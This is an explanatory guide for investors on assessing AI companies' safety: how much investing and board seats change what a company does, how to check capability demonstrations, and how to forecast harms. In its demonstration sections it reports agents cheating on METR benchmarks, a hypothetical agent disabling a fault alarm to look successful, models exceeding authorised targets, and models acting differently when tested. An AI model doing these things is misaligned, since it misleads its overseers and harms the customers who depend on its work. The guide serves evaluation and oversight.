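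That result assumes that shareholders spread their money widely, can vote on the question, and vote as if their own vote might decide it. In the fictional deal, the fund would own 10% and the founders would probably own most of the rest. The fund could easily lose a vote, so its best chance to influence the company comes before it signs.

Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), asked how much selling raises a company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand before they will fund it. For shares of average risk, the increase is roughly

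P × d × s/(1 − s) × (1 − ρ²)

Here P is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, d is the part of the market that concerned investors refuse to hold, s is the fraction of all investors' wealth that concerned investors control, and ρ is the correlation between the excluded shares and the rest of the market. If ρ is high, the excluded shares are easy to replace with others, so the remaining investors need little extra return to hold more of the excluded shares.

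If P is 6%, the excluded companies make up 5% of the market, concerned investors control 20% of the wealth, and ρ is 0.9, the cost of capital rises by about 0.014 percentage points. Caldecott notes that seven companies heavily involved in AI make up about a fifth of the MSCI World, an index of large listed companies. If investors with 20% of the wealth refused to hold any of them, the increase would still be only about 0.06 percentage points, too little to stop many data centres. Berk and van Binsbergen also detected no effect when companies entered or left socially responsible indices.

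Their formula assumes a large stock market where the remaining investors will buy whatever others sell. But a start-up that needs $30 million from one of a handful of funds may have no other offer, or none that comes in time.

*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2025) models a situation closer to the fictional deal. A company chooses between a clean method and a dirty one that earns more, and it can't raise as much money as it would like. Ordinary investors are willing to fund the dirty method. A responsible investor can still change the company's choice by offering better terms for the clean method, which let the company grow larger than it otherwise could.

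To reduce harm, an investor must accept a lower return and judge each investment by the harm that would occur without it. An investor that only wants clean companies in its portfolio will avoid dirty companies and leave them to ordinary investors.

The manager could offer $31 million for the same 10% stake on the condition that the company spends $1 million on tests. The company would lose only time, the fund would pay $1 million, and outsiders would gain $41 million. The extra money would achieve nothing if the company had planned the tests anyway. It would also have little effect on a company with more offers than it needs, which matters most for frontier developers. The sponsor must also be able to enforce the condition.

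### Open Philanthropy's board seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. The foundation received no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board and was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member.

Open Philanthropy was unusually candid about what it wanted from its grant to OpenAI. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), its staff wrote that the case for the grant depended mainly on the partnership and much less on what the money would pay for. They thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk if AI transformed the world within about twenty years. They also said planning ten or more years ahead was very hard, so they preferred a position from which they could respond to many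 possible futures. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

The foundation also wrote that it would review the partnership informally each year and more thoroughly before any renewal, asking whether it had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. But it set no measure for that difference. It disclosed on the page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Those ties probably made it easier for the foundation to talk frankly with OpenAI but harder to judge it impartially.

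Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI gained something other than money, because the foundation endorsed it as a safety project by accepting the seat, and that OpenAI's acceptance endorsed the foundation in return. The foundation said that OpenAI had significant other funding, which supports part of Hoffman's argument, since a grantee that doesn't need a grant has less reason to listen to the funder. But a board member has a vote whether or not the organisation needs the money.

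OpenAI soon needed far more money than any foundation was offering. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, about 33 times the grant. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more of a business, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

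The seat did not stop OpenAI from becoming more commercial. It may have led the board to spend more time on safety, but that is hard to establish from outside. The foundation could have made its own review easier by naming in advance a few decisions it hoped to influence.

### Jaan Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, invested in AI companies because he feared the technology. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). He backed the British AI company DeepMind early and sat on its board, but his fund ended up with only about 1% of the shares, and whatever influence they gave him ended when Google bought the company in 2014.

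In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. He liked the company's focus on safety, but even then he worried that another developer would add to the competition and speed up AI development. He turned down a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted.

By April 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". A group he co-founded had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed it. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be building the kind of systems it was building.

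On the podcast Manifold in April 2026, he said that if a company doesn't want to do something, "I don't think I can make them". He had refused the board seat because it would have been a conflict of interest with his work for non-profits. He also said that each stakeholder had less of a voice as Anthropic grew, and that he played no direct part in its decision to hold back the release of its Mythos model.

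Tallinn also recalled that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, once hoped to build a comfortable lead and then use it to make AI safer. In his account, the plan stopped working once OpenAI, Anthropic and others entered the race. Tallinn had funded both DeepMind and Anthropic, one of the rivals that helped undo the plan. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* that in December 2026 he told the BBC that AI training "needs to stop".

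Tallinn has defended the investments by arguing that Anthropic would have raised as much without him, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that his profits pay for work on AI safety. The first argument is plausible, but it also weakens the original plan. If other investors would readily have replaced his money, investing it did little harm, but threatening to withhold it would also have had little effect. The investments would then have gained him only profits he can give away and some access to the people in charge.

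Moskovitz, another early backer of Anthropic, could attend its board meetings but not vote. He now says that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. The couple moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised more than $80 billion, about 650 times as much as the round that Tallinn led.

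These cases involve a few unusually concerned people at the industry's most sought-after companies, so a sponsor could probably achieve more elsewhere. A $30 million investor matters more to a $300 million company with few other offers. The investor's influence is also likely to be greatest before the first payment, because each later round brings in other investors.

### The case against asking

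Many managers would object that they have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the interests of the people whose money they manage. The $1 million of tests in the fictional deal would cost the fund more than they save it, so a manager who pays for them without permission is giving away the limited partners' money. This is a serious objection to paying for tests but a weak one to asking questions, because asking about shutting off the agents costs almost nothing and the answer may affect the price.

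The manager can also get the partners' permission to spend money on reducing harm to outsiders. Delaware lets the partners in a fund change the manager's duties by contract, so they could agree at the start on a fixed amount for this. Pension trustees have less freedom. The Law Commission for England and Wales concluded in 2014 that they may act on non-financial concerns if they have good reason to think members share them and doing so would not risk significant financial harm to the fund. American law requires the trustees of most private workplace pensions to act solely for the sake of members' benefits.

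Even a strict duty may favour the tests when an investor owns part of the whole market. The pension fund in the earlier example would bear $100,000 of the cost through its 10% share of the venture fund, but halving the chance of disaster would save its other holdings about $205,000 in today's money, at a 2% discount rate.

A manager may also be unable to judge the answers. Someone who invests in dozens of industries can't be an expert on AI agents, and a poorly done review could do harm if hospitals took it as proof of safety. But funds already hire lawyers and accountants to check what they can't judge themselves, and they can hire engineers too. Some of the most useful questions need little expertise. For example, anyone can ask to watch a hospital shut off every agent and keep working for a day. A fund that can't judge deeper questions, such as whether a model behaves differently when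 it detects a test, should leave them to specialists and not tell customers that it has checked.

Another objection is that safety is a regulator's job. A law binds every company, so no fund loses a deal by following it. Voters can also remove the government that wrote the law, but they have no such control over a venture fund. Tallinn's experience supports this view in cases where companies are racing each other. By 2023 he thought the best thing governments could do was cap the computing power developers may use to train new models, a limit no investor could impose on a whole industry.

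But sponsors often see a product before any regulator does, and they can ask for information that the law does not yet require. UKSIF, a British association for sustainable investment, told a parliamentary committee that investors could play a prominent role in promoting transparency about companies' use of AI. It represents investors who already favour this, so its view is unsurprising. Still, a sponsor can ask whether a power company is able to shut off its AI agents without preventing a regulator from asking the same question.

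The growth-first investor would object that if the agents prevent failures in hospitals, every month of testing leaves patients with worse systems. The tests save outsiders an expected $41 million, so a three-month delay would do net harm if the agents would do more than $164 million of good a year from the start. A young company with a few customers is unlikely to do that much good, but a large one might.

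The company can shorten this delay by testing during a limited launch. It could let hospitals use the agents to find faults and write repairs, which technicians would still install, and withhold the product from power companies until the shut-off works. If even that would delay a clearly useful product for a very small reduction in risk, the growth-first investor is right and the sponsor should drop the condition.

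## Checking what a capability demonstration shows

The maintenance company's founders open a copy of a hospital's appointment system that contains a known fault. Within eleven minutes, an agent finds the fault, writes a repair and installs it. The manager of the fictional fund has seen one success, on a fault the founders chose, in a copy they prepared. It makes sense to check first whether software did the work, since nothing else about the demonstration matters if a person did it.

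### Whether the system does the work

UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, a checklist from the University of Tennessee, begins with three questions for a 15-minute call. Can the company give a live, unscripted demonstration using inputs the investor supplies on the spot? What is its gross margin on AI revenue, meaning the share of that revenue left after the direct costs of the service? What do its three biggest customers use the product for every day?

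If the answers are good, UT Ventures suggests then asking how much of the work humans do and requesting server logs that support the claimed rate of automation. The manager can also check whether the company has enough staff to do the work by hand. If it claims 10,000 repairs a month and a technician would need two hours for each, that would take about 125 full-time technicians. A company with 12 people in operations can't be doing that, but one with 150 might be. The manager should count contractors as well as employees.

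The story that Builder.ai had 700 engineers secretly doing its AI's work is probably wrong, though UT Ventures cites it as an example of that practice. Builder.ai was a British start-up that sold custom apps and promoted an AI assistant called Natasha. It raised more than $500 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, according to TechInformed. In May 2025 a lender seized $37 million from its accounts, according to Daily Sabah's *How Microsoft-backed Builder.ai, once valued at $1.5B, collapsed*, and the company became insolvent. News outlets then reported that 700 engineers in India had been pretending to be the AI.

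The Pragmatic Engineer repeated the claim but withdrew it a week later, after talking to former employees. In its article *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, they describe a real code generator that about 15 engineers built using GPT and Claude models. The company also used 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers to build apps for customers, which is probably where the 700 came from. The Financial Times traced the viral claim to an X post by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record of reporting. TechSpot, citing Bloomberg, reports instead that engineers in India coded projects by hand under instructions to imitate AI. Former employees have a reason to defend their work, but their account is more detailed and explains the 700 figure.

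The evidence of false revenue figures is stronger. Builder.ai estimated its 2024 revenue at $220 million and later cut that to about $55 million, according to Financial Times reporting that The Pragmatic Engineer quotes. It cut its 2023 figure from $180 million to about $45 million. TechSpot describes an alleged scheme in which Builder.ai and the Indian company VerSe exchanged nearly identical invoices for services that neither provided. VerSe called the allegation false, eWeek reports, and US prosecutors opened an investigation.

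An unscripted demonstration might not have warned investors, because the code generator apparently worked. They would have learned more by asking how many of the company's roughly 500 current projects came mainly from the code generator, and by comparing its reported revenue with customers' bank payments. The Wall Street Journal had already raised concerns in 2019, and a former executive had sued the company for misleading investors. But Microsoft's investment reassured people, as Sequoia's investment in FTX had.

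### Who chose the task

A genuine agent can still look much better than it is if the seller picks the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A seller who knew which tasks the agent always completed could demonstrate those repeatedly without a failure, even though the agent succeeded only about half the time overall.

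OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar variation in the company's own research work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An investor who saw only the training-run checks would form a much higher opinion of the agents than one who saw only the inference coding.

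The seller can also choose which attempt to show. If an agent succeeds half the time and the company records five attempts, there is a 97% chance that at least one recording shows a success.

The fund can avoid both problems by choosing the tasks at random. Its engineer could ask a hospital for a list of last year's software faults, including any that technicians never fixed, and draw 60 of them. The hospital should not be an existing customer, because the company may have trained its agents on faults from its customers. The founders may reasonably object that their product doesn't cover some kinds of fault. They should list these before the draw, and the manager should note what share of the hospital's faults that leaves out.

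Published test scores need the same care. UT Ventures suggests asking whether the company has released its scores outside its sales presentation, and how ordinary models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google score on the same tests. If an ordinary model repairs as many of the 60 faults as the company's agents do, the fund would not be paying for better agents.

### How often it succeeds

Suppose the agent repairs 20 faults out of 20. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. For 20 runs, this is about 14%, so an agent that fails about one time in seven would still have about a 5% chance of repairing all 20 faults.

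| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an agent completes every run without failing, dividing three by the number of runs gives a rough upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 if one of them fails. The runs also have to be a fair sample of the real work, because repairing the same fault 3,000 times would show only that the agent can repair that fault.

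The acceptable failure rate depends on what happens after a failure. If a technician reviews each repair before installing it, one bad repair in 20 may be acceptable. If the agents install 100,000 repairs a year by themselves, even one failure in 1,000 means 100 bad repairs in running systems.

No realistic number of runs could rule out the $10 billion disaster. At 100,000 repairs a year, a 1% chance of disaster over ten years is one disaster per 100 million repairs. Testing for a rate that low would take about 300 million runs without a disaster. The manager would do better to find out how far the damage from a bad repair could spread and how quickly a customer could undo it. UT Ventures treats having no way to reverse an agent's actions as a sign of possible catastrophic failure.

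Long jobs also fail more often than short ones. An agent that succeeds at 98% of steps will finish a 50-step job only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰) if failures are independent and it can't recover from a mistake. If it corrects half of its mistakes, that rises to about 61%. Real failures are seldom independent, as METR's GPT-5 results show, so the manager should measure success on whole jobs instead of inferring it from a demonstration of one step.

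*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Requiring consistent success across repeated tries and related questions lowered the average to 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

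These scores probably understate how well models answer easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the test around questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters less for an agent that mostly reads code. But the single-try scores come from the same questions, so the test still shows how much a single try can overstate reliability.

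The difference was far larger for some of the 18 models tested, which included faster models as well as the most capable ones. A company might use an expensive model in its demonstration and a cheaper one for customers, so the manager should ask to see the version customers will use.

### Whether the test measures the job

Even a high success rate is useful only if the test resembles the work. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows how much can lie between the two. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the human time rises. One way to write the curve is

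P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls. A 50% time horizon of 40 hours means that the agent should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert 40 hours, not that it can work alone for 40 hours.

A hospital would want a much higher success rate than 50%. If b is 1, the same agent reaches 80% success on ten-hour tasks and 99% on tasks of about 24 minutes. The 24-minute figure is a guess based on the shape of the curve. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

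METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can grade, and the professionals who attempt them start with little background knowledge, like a new employee. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. A hospital's software is likely to be messy, and a repair might pass every automatic check but remove an odd feature that one ward depends on.

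Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference between tests and ordinary work using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Benchmark scores implied that agents could complete tasks, at 80% success, 33 times as long as OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google saw. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam had to convert a general index of AI capability into METR's units. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, which would make the agents look weaker. Even if the true multiple were five, a sponsor who used a test score to forecast everyday performance would badly overestimate it.

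Agents can also pass a test by cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recounts that in June 2026 METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A maintenance agent could cheat by switching off the alarm that reports a fault. An automatic test that checks only the alarm would record a successful repair, so the fund's engineer should review some of the repairs recorded as successful as well as the failed ones.

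Tests with automatic grading also leave out most work that needs judgement. In November 2026 METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding whether a hospital should repair or replace an old system is probably more like that task than like fixing a known fault.

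### Whether it works for the customer

A customer cares whether its staff get more done with the agents than without them. METR tested this with experienced programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

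Those tools are now old, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Neither result was statistically clear, since the confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

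METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR called the data very weak evidence about the size of the benefit.

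Asking users how much time they save is easier but less reliable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI added to the value of their work, possibly because they knew people in the earlier trial had misjudged AI's effect. Satisfied customers are a good sign for sales, but the manager shouldn't treat their estimates as measurements.

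The maintenance company could run its own trial at one hospital. For each new non-urgent fault, a coin toss would decide whether technicians work alone or with the agents. The hospital would record all staff time, including time spent checking the agents' work, and whether the fault came back within three months. Including every non-urgent fault would prevent technicians from holding back the ones they would rather give to an agent.

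The trial should happen soon after the agents arrive, before technicians become unwilling or unable to work without them. METR's second trial covered more than 800 tasks, and its results were still consistent with either a modest gain or a small loss, so a trial with 200 faults would probably detect only a large benefit or a serious problem.

### How a demonstration can understate a system

Small improvements at each step have a large effect on long jobs, so a manager who applies all these checks and concludes that the agents are too unreliable to matter may also be mistaken. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance of finishing a 50-step job changes as follows.

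| Success at each step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99.5% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

An agent that fails most long jobs today might therefore need only a slightly better model to finish most of them. If the company rents its model from a larger developer, the agent could improve this much without any work by the company's engineers.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, models could finish tasks that take a person around ten working weeks.

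The speed of AI improvement is better established than the length of task AI can complete. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with different assumptions about how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

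How hard it is to multiply the length of task an AI system can complete depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A founder who shows a tenfold improvement should say what task length it started from.

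The tests go out of date within months. Only five of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) released in January take people 16 hours or more, and by May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above that length. Kelly and colleagues chose their easy questions in May and June because leading models sometimes got them wrong, and by November the best models answered nearly all of them on a single try.

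Forecasters who follow AI closely have also guessed too low. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how its author, who works at METR, made predictions for 2026 in January and considered those on software engineering much too conservative a month later. Another group measured how long a task models can handle without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it expected them to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

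A new model can change how an agent behaves as well as what it can do. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond an authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, though a score of 0% is weaker evidence if the test had few runs. The next model could be worse, so the fund's test results apply only to the model the company used.

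UT Ventures suggests asking for the hardest thing the company's AI can do today that it could not do 12 months ago. For a more exact answer, the manager could have the company run the same 60 faults with the model it used a year earlier. Suppose the old model repaired 15 of them and the current one repairs 36. The agents still fail 40% of the time, so a hospital needs a technician to watch them. But if the next model repairs 57, the hospital may decide it no longer needs the technician, and the remaining failures would then reach running systems unchecked. The fund plans to own its shares for about seven years, so it should ask how the company would handle those unchecked failures, even if today's agents are far from reliable enough to work without a technician.

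## Estimating consequences ten years ahead

No test of the maintenance company's agents can show whether hospitals will stop employing technicians to watch the agents, because that is the hospitals' decision. To estimate effects on patients in ten years, the fictional fund's manager has to work through several steps, and the software determines only the first.

### From a capability to its effects

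The agents become able to install repairs without review, and hospitals and power companies adopt them. After a few years, these customers rely on the agents and no longer train technicians. Then a faulty repair spreads, and hospital wards go back to paper records for weeks. Finally someone responds, perhaps a government requiring hospitals to keep a manual backup. People often leave out this response, although it can prevent much of the harm if it comes early enough.

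Each step has its own speed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matched doctors in research often needed another three to five years for approval, integration and training. The maintenance company sells a coding tool to hospitals, so hospitals could adopt it at either pace. The faster pace seems more likely if regulators don't treat the agents as medical devices.

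Tracing a single chain of causes is also too simple. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that complex systems contain feedback loops and that accidents rarely have one root cause. For example, if one hospital saves money by cutting technicians, others face pressure to do the same, and the resulting shortage of technicians leads to more cuts.

Hendrycks and Mazeika break a risk into hazard × exposure × vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. The multiplication and division signs mean only that the factors interact. For the maintenance company, the hazard is a bad repair, exposure is the number of connected customers, and vulnerability is how much each customer depends on the agents. A hospital that can run on paper for a week has some ability to cope.

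### Five ways to fill in the steps

Extending a trend works best for capabilities, and only for a year or two. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that AI could complete half-hour software tasks with 80% success, and that the length of task it could complete at that rate had doubled about every seven months. If that continued for ten years, the task length would reach about 36 years of full-time work. At the 3.6-month doubling time mentioned earlier, it would reach 2.7 million years. Neither figure is a usable forecast, but both suggest planning for much more capable agents well before year ten.

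Past technologies can suggest how a trend might end. Bengio and colleagues note that the speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Computing power on chips, however, kept doubling about every two years for five decades. A founder will naturally prefer the comparison with chips, so the manager should compare at least two technologies that turned out differently. Past technologies are probably more useful for estimating the effects of reliance on AI than for predicting its progress. For example, the manager could ask a hospital how long its staff remained able to work on paper after it introduced electronic records.

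Scenarios help with steps that depend on people's choices. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), describes them as tools for stress-testing policy, not predictions. The fund might imagine that agents improve quickly but hospitals adopt them slowly, and check whether its plan would still work. Like the four investor scenarios described earlier, these scenarios don't show how likely an outcome is, and a vivid scenario can seem more probable than it is. A study from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), also warns planners against settling on the future they find comfortable.

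A forecasting panel can put a probability on a precise question, but small changes in wording can change the forecast a great deal. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They recommend asking how a forecast would change under different decisions. The manager would learn more from separate estimates of the chance of a serious failure with and without a manual backup than from a single overall figure.

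AI systems have made forecasts much cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots, but the margin was not statistically significant. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that researchers still need to learn how well AI handles less traditional questions, including conditional ones, which are the kind a sponsor most needs answered.

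The manager can also imagine the failure and work backwards. Suppose it is 2036 and forty hospitals cannot restore their appointment systems. The manager, an engineer and a hospital technician each write down separately how it happened, then compare their accounts. The technician may think of something the others missed, such as staff ignoring an alarm after months of false ones. The exercise helps find missing steps but is a poor way to judge how likely they are, since almost any disaster seems plausible once someone has explained it.

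### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting to see what happens is risky for a sponsor, even though it would remove much of this guesswork. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, explained that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but they cannot yet foresee its social effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is often so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds that by then many people have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

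Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

The choice is rarely between full knowledge and full control, since knowledge grows and control shrinks gradually. Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve the problem and argued for decisions that people can correct later. For the maintenance company, that means recording every repair in a form a technician can read and making each repair easy to undo. Both measures would be useful even if the manager failed to predict what would go wrong.

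They are also easier to build in at the start. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense that estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. The figure is old and may not hold for AI, where a company can replace the underlying model every few months. But it would still be hard to separate hundreds of customers' systems after connecting them.

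### A checklist for safety work

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a 15-item questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", to help researchers check whether their safety work reduces existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's long-term future. A sponsor can adapt it to a smaller question, as the table does for the $1 million of testing and redesign that the fund might ask the maintenance company to do.

| Item | Question and reason for it | Possible answer for the $1 million of work |
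|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview | How does the work reduce risk, and what would change your mind? | It halves the chance that a bad repair spreads |
| 2. Direct effects | Which hazards, weaknesses or failures does it address? | Faulty repairs; agents that nobody can stop |
| 3. Diffuse effects | Which indirect causes does it improve, such as safety culture or incident reports? | Staff practise working without agents |
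| 4. What's at stake | Could it prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life? | Yes, if hospitals and power companies might fail together |
| 5. Result fragility | Does the result depend on strong assumptions or weak models? Untested ideas are often worth little | Yes, if the company tests only the current model |
| 6. Problem difficulty | Is it implausible that any system could do this much better than people? Future AI may make the work obsolete | No; software may become better at checking repairs |
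| 7. Human unreliability | Does it depend on people being reliable? | Yes, if a technician must notice an alarm |
| 8. Competitive pressures | Does it cost much usefulness? If so, it may not last without regulation | Yes, if it delays sales |
| 9. Overview of the balance | How does it improve safety more than general capability? | A shut-off doesn't make agents better at repairs |
| 10. Red teaming | How might it speed up AI or bring risks sooner? | Power companies may buy the agents earlier |
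| 11. General tasks | Does it advance tasks that ordinary AI research already pursues? | Yes, if the redesign improves fault-finding |
| 12. General goals | Does it improve broad abilities such as planning or efficiency? | Yes, if agents plan repairs better |
| 13. General aptitude | Does general intelligence or education predict this ability in people? If so, it may be a general capability | Yes for writing repairs; no for obeying a shut-off |
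| 14. Safety via capabilities | Does the safety come from making the system more capable? | Yes, if the company just buys a better model |
| 15. Other | What else is uncertain? | Whether hospitals will keep their technicians |

A tick beside any of items 5 to 8 or 11 to 14 is a warning, though Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that no single answer settles whether the work reduces risk. One of their completed examples covers adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on deliberately misleading pictures. It gets a tick for competitive pressures because it makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train. Most real-world image classifiers therefore did not use it.

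Items 9 to 14 concern whether the work advances general capability more than safety. This matters because customers may use a safer agent more. Suppose the redesign cuts the share of bad repairs from 2% to 1%, but customers then let the agents make a million repairs a year instead of 100,000. Bad repairs would rise from 2,000 to 10,000 a year. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend measuring the effect on general capability as well as on safety. The manager should also ask how much more work customers would give the improved agents.

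There is little evidence that anyone outside Hendrycks and Mazeika's circle uses the sheet. They completed it for five existing papers, some their own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which they wrote with a colleague, cites the work, but a citation doesn't show that anyone answered the questions. They designed the sheet for researchers, so a sponsor would need to add questions about customers and profits.

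### Three uncertain factors

The manager might quantify the faulty repair that spreads by multiplying three factors. Each is three times higher at the top of its range than at the bottom.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Customers relying on the agents in year ten | 200 | 600 |
| Chance that a bad repair spreads to all of them | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Harm to outsiders per customer | $20 million | $60 million |
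| Expected harm | $20 million | $540 million |

The highest estimate is 27 times the lowest (3 × 3 × 3), although none of the three ranges is unusually wide. The $100 million used in earlier sections falls between the two estimates.

The three factors are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 90% range of only about sevenfold. But the errors may well be related. A company with 600 customers may run the same software for all of them, which would also make it easier for a fault to spread.

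The average can also mislead. If each factor is equally likely to be low or high, the eight possible combinations have an average harm of $160 million. Half of them come to $60 million or less, while the worst one accounts for 42% of the average. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on forecasting AI catastrophe, makes the same point about chains whose factors are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The manager should therefore look at the range as well as the average.

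Some decisions are the same anywhere in the range. The $1 million of testing and redesign halves the expected harm, so it saves outsiders between $10 million and $270 million, ignoring discounting. The manager doesn't need a better estimate to know that the benefit to outsiders exceeds the cost.

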